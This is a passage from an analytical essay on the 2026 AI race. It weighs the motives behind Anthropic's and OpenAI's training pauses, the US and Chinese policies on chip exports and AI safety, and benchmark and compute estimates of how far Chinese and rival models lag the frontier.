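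Other readers replied that Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain by faking a pause, and that an employee would probably expose it. Another, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, which is harder to explain by a chip shortage. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to let in could settle the question if they saw the original training schedule, which Amodei has not published.

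The companies' plans to sell shares are another possible motive. Nolan noted that both were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar public offerings when they revealed their summer pauses, and seemed to be competing to look more responsible without losing customers. A company about to go public would want to reassure investors and regulators after an accident. This explains the November delay less well, because Amodei announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The announcement could no longer raise the offering price, and investors usually dislike news that the next product will be late. A listed company also faces penalties for misleading its shareholders, which makes the announcement somewhat more credible.

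Some critics think large developers want safety rules in order to burden smaller ones, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has been accused of "regulatory capture". Lehane replies that strict requirements should apply only to the few well-funded companies at the frontier, not to start-ups. This answers the complaint about burdening smaller developers, but a limit on how fast the frontier moves could still protect the companies already there. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may mean only that no developer should lose ground by being careful, but for a leading company, keeping its commercial advantage also means staying ahead.

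The complaint that the pauses were too short to matter is harder to answer. They lasted two weeks and 11 days, while training a model takes months, and OpenAI's products kept running during both. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

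### Can one company's pause help?

Even a genuine pause may achieve little if everyone else carries on. Dearnaley used illustrative numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. In the example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and 60% if another company does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%, but it falls to 60% if Anthropic quits.

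A short delay can be worthwhile on the same numbers. Suppose six weeks of extra safety work lowers Anthropic's chance of being first from 50% to 45%. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance that Anthropic's own AI goes well from 80% to a little over 82%. A company can therefore sensibly reject a full stop and still slow down alone. But this reasoning depends on the company's confidence in itself, so if OpenAI's leaders trust OpenAI more than Anthropic, they can use the same calculation to justify staying in the race.

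Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes this strategy for a different reason. He argues that by staying in front to set an example, Anthropic also leads others to race towards superintelligence. He thinks this trade-off is not worthwhile, because even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate and a company can set an example from second place.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, called Amodei's second essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States could not do this alone because its lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious,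 and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. The two sides disagree mainly about how long safety research needs. Delays of weeks and months could provide a useful share of that time if a year or two is enough, but if the research needs many years, a six-week delay would add little, whether or not rivals match it.

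### Did rising perceived risk slow the race?

The fifth prediction is that a competitor will slow down when it sees more danger. The clearest example is Anthropic, which dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, citing its competitors. Nine months later, after Amodei had become more worried, the company delayed its next model on its own.

But Anthropic's position in the race had also changed. In February it had set two conditions for delaying a model, one of which was being ahead. By November it had more revenue than OpenAI, and its leaders may have felt they had time to spare. A bigger lead alone could have made Anthropic more careful, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, so the November delay fits both explanations.

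Greater perceived risk explains OpenAI's August pause better than a comfortable lead does, because OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue at the time. However, the accident in July had also given OpenAI ordinary commercial reasons to be careful.

Higher perceived risk has not ended the race. Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic each released three major models, and on 30 November Altman and Brockman still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* can never restart once they stop, but both companies resumed training within weeks. Their conduct looks more like the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's other model, which lasts only while both firms hold back. Neither company has yet had to respond to the other racing ahead. If a rival releases a clearly stronger model before January, Anthropic will have to decide whether to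 keep waiting.

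## Do the United States and China act like racing states?

One of Amodei's reasons for not stopping AI development altogether is that an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. This is a prediction about how governments behave, and the United States and China have made enough decisions about AI since 2022 to show whether they act like racing states.

We would expect a racing state to fund the technology, deny it to its rival, loosen safety rules that slow its own developers, and respond to its rival's moves. Funding is the weakest evidence of these, because governments subsidize many industries they expect to grow. Denying the technology to a rival is better evidence because it reduces sales for the state's own companies, but governments also keep military technology from enemies they are not racing. Loosening safety rules is closest to the behavior that race models describe.

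In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes more care as its lead grows, and holding the rival back widens the lead as much as moving forward does. So a state that succeeds in holding its rival back should become more careful at home. A state that cut off its rival's supply of chips and dropped its own safety rules at the same time would be acting as if its lead were still small or its enmity toward the rival very high.

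### Chip bans and chip sales

On 7 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration began restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The administration tightened the controls in October 2023, to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits, and again in December 2024.

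President Trump's administration has been less consistent. In April 2025, eleven weeks after DeepSeek released R1, it began requiring an export licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In July it let sales resume. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, set out the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had refused such sales by default, and now they would consider each application. Nvidia may ship China at most one H200 for every two it ships to American customers, and must show that the sales won't delay American orders. Officials still refuse sales of faster chips by default.

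On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the administration tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been training models on advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres anywhere to have a licence if they use such chips to supply "significant volumes" of computing power to companies based in China. It also requires a licence to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. It exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts, so officials seem to have been aiming at advanced AI models and not at Chinese internet companies in general.

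Officials can present either selling or banning chips as a way to win. When the H200 rule came out, Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chinese developers who rely on Nvidia have less reason to buy from Huawei. But if sales and bans both count as racing, no chip policy could count against the theory. A stricter test is each step's direct effect on the rival's computing power. By that test, the H200 sales contradict the theory, even with the cap.

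### From "Winning the Race" to a voluntary accord

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. The Republican Party had promised to revoke it in its platform the previous July, so the decision was not a reaction to DeepSeek.

The government's direct reaction to R1 was limited. Several federal agencies and states barred DeepSeek's app from official devices, mainly over concern about where users' data went. Only the licence requirement for H20 chips might have slowed DeepSeek itself. It lasted about three months, and the Biden administration had already considered restricting the chip.

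The administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. It wanted to remove regulations, speed up the building of data centres, and steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. This is the clearest American case of loosening rules in the name of a race. The administration wrote that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. That prize is unusual for a race model, because a country can win it by selling widely, without being the first to build any particular system. The plan also called for research into controlling AI systems and for government tests of frontier models' dangers.

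By 2026 the US government was sometimes asking for caution. It asked Anthropic to limit access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A state interested only in speed wouldn't have made these requests. But they may have been partly meant to keep models that are good at hacking away from foreign rivals.

Trump's statements were inconsistent that autumn. When Amodei and others called for a slower pace in mid-September, Trump answered "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026). The Associated Press reported that he also called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later, he brought the industry's leaders to the White House to sign a safety pact.

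OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies agreed to set up internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all three (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Since the accord neither relaxes an existing rule nor requires anyone to slow down, it provides little evidence for or against racing.

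Reuters reported in early November that Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. This position is close to the middle zone in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each side will hold back only if the other does. But on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation as Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

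### China's plans and the chips it turned away

In 2017 the Chinese government set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its later plans put more weight on using AI. Under the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, it aims for 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in areas from factories to public services.

The Chinese state has invested heavily in chips. A national semiconductor fund launched in May 2024 had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), close to the $52.7 billion that the United States set aside for its chip industry in 2022. A national fund for AI, set up in January 2025, had only 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Alphabet planned to invest about nine times as much that year.

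China has also kept rules that slow its developers. Companies need official approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, which explains at least part of the five and a half months between Baidu's demonstration of Ernie Bot and its general release. These checks mostly concern political content, but officials have more recently turned to the dangers that race models describe. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that a government framework published in September 2026 lists loss of control among the risks of AI, and that officials plan a law covering the technology's whole life cycle.

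Surprisingly, China turned down American chips. On the day the United States eased its H200 rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted Sacks's remark that China was "rejecting" the chip. In July 2026, Chinese officials agreed to let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy some. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The first deliveries followed in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

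By November, hundreds of thousands of H200s were idle in Hong Kong because officials would not let them into the mainland, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026). *600,000 Nvidia H200 chips stranded in Hong Kong* (Mark, 2026) traces the 600,000 figure to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. If that figure is right, the idle chips could have performed 10²⁶ operations in about five days, assuming each ran at 40% of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Biden's order had required developers to report training runs of that size.

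### Is China racing towards general AI?

People who think China's leaders are racing point to the 2030 goal, the semiconductor fund and an April 2023 statement in which the Politburo told officials to take the development of general AI seriously. They add that the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have publicly said they aim to build human-level or superhuman AI, and that the government can direct private companies. This view is common in Congress. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, called the country "our foremost enemy" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), and praised the November rule for protecting "America's lead in the AI race".

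Those who doubt that China is racing say that the Chinese phrase in the Politburo statement can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot, and that companies' ambitions are not state policy. They point to AI Plus and the modest size of the national AI fund. Thorbecke adds that China's rulers are preoccupied with control and have little to gain from machines that might escape it.

The idle chips are the best evidence for the doubters. A government that expected the first general AI to decide everything within two or three years would send them to its best laboratory rather than leave them in Hong Kong or make each company justify its order. The refusal makes more sense as part of a longer contest, in which China gives up some speed now so that its own chip makers have customers. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) read the July decision this way, as temporary relief for companies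 short of training capacity while self-sufficiency remained the goal.

Two things weaken the inference. Chinese companies were still renting advanced chips abroad, so officials could protect domestic chip makers without cutting developers off completely. And in Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard waits if it is too weak to win even by cutting corners. China might be holding back because it is behind, in which case it could start to race if the gap narrowed. Its conduct so far is still evidence against a crash programme.

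### A channel for AI incidents

The two governments have also tried to talk. Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president.

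Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived talks between the United States and China about AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that concern in both capitals led officials to explore an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China that May. During the visit, the two presidents agreed on a dialogue between their governments about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This is some of the best evidence that higher perceived risk can change what states do, because the Trump administration had shown little interest in such talks but took them up within weeks of Mythos's appearance.

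The main result came from Xi's state visit to Washington in September. In Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of outcomes, the two sides agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from a White House fact sheet, except that the American text uses "SI", for super intelligence. Both texts also announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

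Journalists compared the channel to the nuclear hotline, but neither government used the word "hotline" in these passages. They did not define an incident, name who would answer a call, or set a date for the channel to open. Even with a working hotline, the two countries could still be racing. The United States and the Soviet Union set theirs up in 1963 and went on building nuclear weapons for decades. Racing states that fear a shared disaster have good reason to warn each other about accidents, and doing so slows neither of them down.

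The November meeting in Shenzhen added little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but, Thorbecke writes, gave no details.

China has proposed much broader cooperation, including a world AI organization, which it proposed in July 2025. In June 2026, a commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper rejected an "AI Iron Curtain" (South China Morning Post, *World does not want AI Iron Curtain, China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). These proposals could be sincere, but a follower would also want them, because rules that slow everyone hold back the leader most.

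Some other countries have fuelled the race, while others have tried to slow it. Some in South-East Asia hosted the data centres that gave Chinese developers access to American chips. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks. There is no evidence yet that the United States or China will change course because of it.

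### Does one state's move follow the other's?

The quickest responses have been in trade. The United States tightened its chip controls on 2 December 2024, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In late September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. China condemned the November 2026 rule within a day and promised countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

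There is much less evidence that the two countries' policies on AI development respond to each other. China set up its national AI fund three days before R1 came out, and AI Plus grew out of earlier plans. China published a global governance plan three days after the American AI Action Plan, but at a conference held every July. When the United States offered more chips, China turned most of them away. Neither country's record shows officials dropping a safety rule because the other side had dropped one. In a reaction function, b looks large for export restrictions and close to zero for safety rules.

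The table shows whether each main move fits the race models' predictions, judged by its direct effect. A move fits them if it speeds up the state's own AI, slows the rival's, or relaxes safety rules, and contradicts them if it does the opposite.

| State | Move | Coding | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Chip subsidies, 2022 | Fits | Followed pandemic shortages |
| US | Chip controls, 2022–24 | Fits | Military rivalry alone could explain them |
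| US | Order to report safety tests, 2023 | Contradicts | Required reports, not delays |
| US | Revoking that order, January 2025 | Fits | An earlier campaign promise |
| US | H20 licence, April 2025 | Fits | Lasted three months |
| US | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Fits | Included some safety research |
| US | H20 and H200 sales, 2025–26 | Contradicts | May keep China dependent on American chips |
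| US | Requests to limit access to models, 2026 | Contradicts | May also keep hacking tools from rivals |
| US | White House accord, September 2026 | Neutral | Voluntary |
| US | Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Fits | Followed a scandal at home |
| China | Approval of chatbots, from 2023 | Contradicts | Largely about political content |
| China | Chip and AI funds, 2024–25 | Fits | AI fund small beside American companies' budgets |
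| China | Controls on minerals, 2024–25 | Fits | Retaliation in a trade dispute |
| China | AI Plus, 2025 | Neutral | Wide use could help pay for frontier research |
| China | Limits on American chips, 2025–26 | Contradicts | Builds up Chinese chip makers for later |
| China | Proposals for global governance, 2023–26 | Neutral | A follower gains if the leader slows |
| Both | Incident channel, September 2026 | Neutral | Racers also want to avoid accidents |

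### Trade, lobbying and domestic politics

Trade bargaining explains many of these moves. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what China promised that November, including an end to its controls on rare earths and to its retaliation against American chip makers. The incident channel was also part of a larger package. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes it alongside tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and a two-month extension of the trade truce. The Chinese list includes it with police cooperation on drugs and the loan of two giant pandas.

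Bargaining explains the remote-access rule less well. Trump often makes threats over technology before meeting Xi, as The Straits Times noted, and a threat is useful in a negotiation only if he can withdraw it. But the rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the planned meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Lobbying is the simplest explanation for the chip sales. Nvidia had pressed for them, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump shortly before the H20 came back on sale. The government also stood to gain, as Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips the day after it eased the H200 rule (Mayer Brown, 2026). But lobbying can't explain the controls, because Nvidia opposed them.

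Domestic politics probably determined when the November rule came out. Journalists had reported that the Commerce Department ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and Democrats had just won control of Congress. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) adds that Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month. The Commerce Department's own announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Such a scandal could hurt the administration only because many in Congress already believed that China must not have the chips. Domestic pressure may therefore be one way a race affects policy.

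Talk of a race is poor evidence by itself that states are racing, because people use it to win arguments at home. Trump used it against Americans who wanted to slow down. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China used it to argue for a general AI programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The administration cited the need to protect American leadership to justify both selling the H200 and restricting remote access. Since the same argument was used for opposite policies, we can't use it to predict which one a government will choose.

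The October 2022 controls and the remote-access rule are the hardest moves to explain without a race. Presidents from different parties imposed them, they cost American companies sales, and they targeted the computing power needed for advanced AI. But they could equally come from a long military rivalry in which AI is one important technology among several. A government relaxing its precautions because its rival was catching up would be more specific evidence of a race. The Action Plan is the closest example, but Trump had promised to deregulate AI before DeepSeek gave officials in Washington a reason to worry about the US lead.

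## How large are the leads, and how long do they last?

By most recent measures, the United States leads China by about half a year, while the two best American developers are often only weeks apart. Both figures depend on how a lead is measured, and three measures are common.

The simplest measure of a lead is the score gap on an index that combines many tests, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates how hard each test is from the results of all the models that took it, then gives each model a single score. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

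To turn a score gap into months, divide it by the index's average monthly gain. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, or about 1.17 points a month. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 162.5, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 157.3. The lead was therefore

(162.5 − 157.3) / 1.17 ≈ 4.4 months.

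Another measure is how long a rival takes to match a given score. K3 came out on 16 July 2026, 4.4 months after GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to score at least as high. The previous record-holder, which scored slightly below K3, came out 5.3 months before K3. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that measuring from the next model above understates the lag and measuring from the next one below overstates it, so fitting a smooth line is better. Epoch's trend line reached K3's score around 10 February, which makes the lag 5.1 months. K3's score is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, so the true lag could be anywhere from three to seven months.

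Preference ratings come from users who see two models' answers to the same question and pick the better one. As in chess, the difference in ratings, d, predicts how often the higher-rated model wins:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Stanford University's latest AI Index put the top American model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). On a preference scale where the leader has 1,500 points, 2.7% would be about 40 points, and users would choose the leader's answer 56% of the time. This may understate the difference in capability, because people asking everyday questions may not notice which of two strong models is more capable. We also can't convert a percentage gap into months without knowing how fast the scores rise.

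### Three gaps since 2023

OpenAI had a clear lead in 2023. On Epoch's scores, Anthropic took nearly a year to match GPT-4, Google 14 months and Meta 16. By August 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.8 points apart, or about three weeks of progress. Google was 4.6 months behind the leader, xAI 5.4 and Meta 6.3. Google's best-scoring model was from its smaller Flash line. These figures don't include GPT-6 or Gemini 4, which came out later.

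The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic did not shrink steadily. Anthropic took about five months to match OpenAI's o1 and seven to match o3. With so few models, small score differences can also change the estimates substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.03 points below GPT-5. If that counts as a match, Anthropic was 3.6 months behind GPT-5. Otherwise, it was six months behind.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also took 16 months to match GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 3.1 was the first to do so. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were three months and 7 points behind closed models, which companies offer only as a service. It put the gap at four months and 8 points for the first months of 2026.

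Those two numbers imply different leads. At the average monthly gain, 8 points is nearly seven months. Epoch compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The likely reason is that a lag measures how long the follower took to match a closed model's earlier score, while a score gap measures how far the best closed model has advanced since then. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's index after only 3.4 months, with a score of 51, but by then Fable 5 had 60. The score gap is more useful for a race model because it shows how far the follower still has to go.

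In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extrapolated open models' shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero around that date. In October, open models were still six to seven months behind in computer security, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets similar results in its own tests. In the spring, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, from June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

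The table uses Epoch's scores to show how long Chinese developers took to match some of the American record-holders.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 6 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 7 |
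| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by 1 September 2026 | Nearly 6 so far |

The lag fell sharply in 2024 and has shown no clear trend since. (The 18 months for GPT-4 exceeds Epoch's maximum of 14, probably because Epoch has since recalculated its scores and GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points.) But the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the index's growth nearly doubled in 2024. Models that don't reason step by step had been gaining 6 points a year, so a six-month lag meant a gap of 3 points, compared with 7 at the present rate.

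### Where the scores mislead

Some tests have become too easy to separate strong models. CAISI gave five models competition mathematics problems, and all five scored between 97% and 100%. The same models scored between 42% and 80% on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do more of this tuning, which would make its estimate of their lag too small. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would raise Epoch's estimate of the lag from four months to nearly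 eight. However, people running private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may make the models look worse than they are.

Estimates of the gap can vary widely even for one model, such as Kimi K3. Moonshot described it as performing "competitively" with Fable 5 (Gordon 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* gives a median guess that K3 was six months behind and says its test results probably overstate its abilities. When British and American government evaluators tested models on exploiting software flaws, K3 scored 32% and the leading American models averaged 76% (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert 2026) objects to treating the gap as a single distance because that hides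 which abilities a model has.

Models with nearly equal scores on the index can still differ widely on particular tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are less than a point apart on the index, but GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. On a test of fixing faults reported in real software projects, Opus 4.8 led by 87% to 81%.

### Turnover at the top

Between March 2023 and August 2026, eighteen models in turn held the top score on Epoch's index. First place passed from one company to another nine times, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies had held first place for a median of 84 days when they lost it, and the median for a single model was 49 days. But OpenAI held first place for about 80% of the period, including nearly a year with GPT-4.

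In eight of the nine changes of leader, the new leader was ahead by less than three points, which is about the uncertainty in a typical score, so a few of these changes may be noise. Buyers also rank the companies differently than the index does. Anthropic earned the most on OpenRouter in nearly every week that Zhang and colleagues studied, although OpenAI has topped the index most of the time since 2024.

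This turnover is hard to reconcile with the patent-race model in which a tiny head start makes the rival quit at once. It seems more consistent with the version in which followers can leap ahead of the leader.

### Models the public can't use

Release dates can also put the wrong company in first place, because companies finish models well before they sell them. Epoch AI's data list OpenAI's o3 as published in December 2024 but released in April 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place for 16 days just before that release. If o3 counted from December, Google would not have led that spring, assuming the model OpenAI announced was as good as the one it released.

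Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, gives rare evidence of a lead that public rankings missed. CAISI tested it alongside public models, with some of the companies' safeguards turned off. Anthropic's lead was large in exploiting software flaws, where Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. It was small or absent on other tests. The two models nearly tied on PortBench, and GPT-5.5 did better on a second hacking test, about 71% to 66%. The public index showed OpenAI in front until Anthropic released Fable 5, a similar model, in June.

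There is almost no evidence about models that companies keep entirely to themselves. A developer can score its own models, but it can't run its internal tests on a rival's unreleased ones. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used a version of Epoch's index that included internal tests when it evaluated Mythos Preview. If a developer compares its newest internal model with a rival's newest public one, it will overestimate its lead. Race models predict conduct from what competitors believe about the lead, so this mistake could make a leader more careful than it would be if it knew its true position.

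### A larger gap in computing power

China is much further behind in computing power than in the quality of its models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the country's largest. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much power the computers inside could use, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings held. They estimated that the site had as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much.

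The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a 14-fold gap is worth

ln 14 / ln 3.3 ≈ 2.2 years.

The lead is 2.9 years using the low estimate for Horinger and 1.7 years using the high one. If growth slows, the same ratio will mean a longer lead.

Two sites can't represent two countries, and Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, some of them abroad. But the gap in total output is also large. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The gap between the two sites also looks unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. That is less than double its present size, while world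 capacity would more than quadruple by then at its recent pace.

### How followers catch up

Chinese developers can stay only half a year behind with so few chips because reaching a given level of ability takes much less computing than it used to. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 three years earlier, and K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4.

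The methods behind such savings spread in several ways. DeepSeek described in a public paper how it trained R1. Researchers take what they know to their next employer, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Open weights let a newcomer skip the most expensive stage of training. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

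Followers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder suggests this as a possible reason for K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws. This is plausible because a follower can copy only skills that appear in the answers, and American companies block many answers about hacking. But nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation, so outsiders can't tell how far behind the company would be without it.

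In an essay with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that America mostly needs to avoid making it easier for China to catch up, and warns that China could win with American computing power. Anthropic would benefit from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors, but the gap in chips does suggest that Chinese developers would struggle more if they had to rely on Huawei alone.

### AI that speeds up AI research

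Leads could grow if AI does more of the work of improving AI. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and builds a model that makes its research 50% faster. In the next six months, it makes as much progress as it used to make in nine. The follower then builds an equally good model and speeds up by the same amount. The gap in ability has grown by half, but the follower is still six months behind.

The lag itself will grow only if the follower gets less help from an equally capable model than the leader did. This might happen because the follower has too few chips, since a company with a fourteenth of the computing power can run far fewer AI researchers at once. The American advantage in chips could therefore become a much longer lead in capability. A leader could also keep its best model to itself, so that rivals couldn't use it for research or train on its answers.

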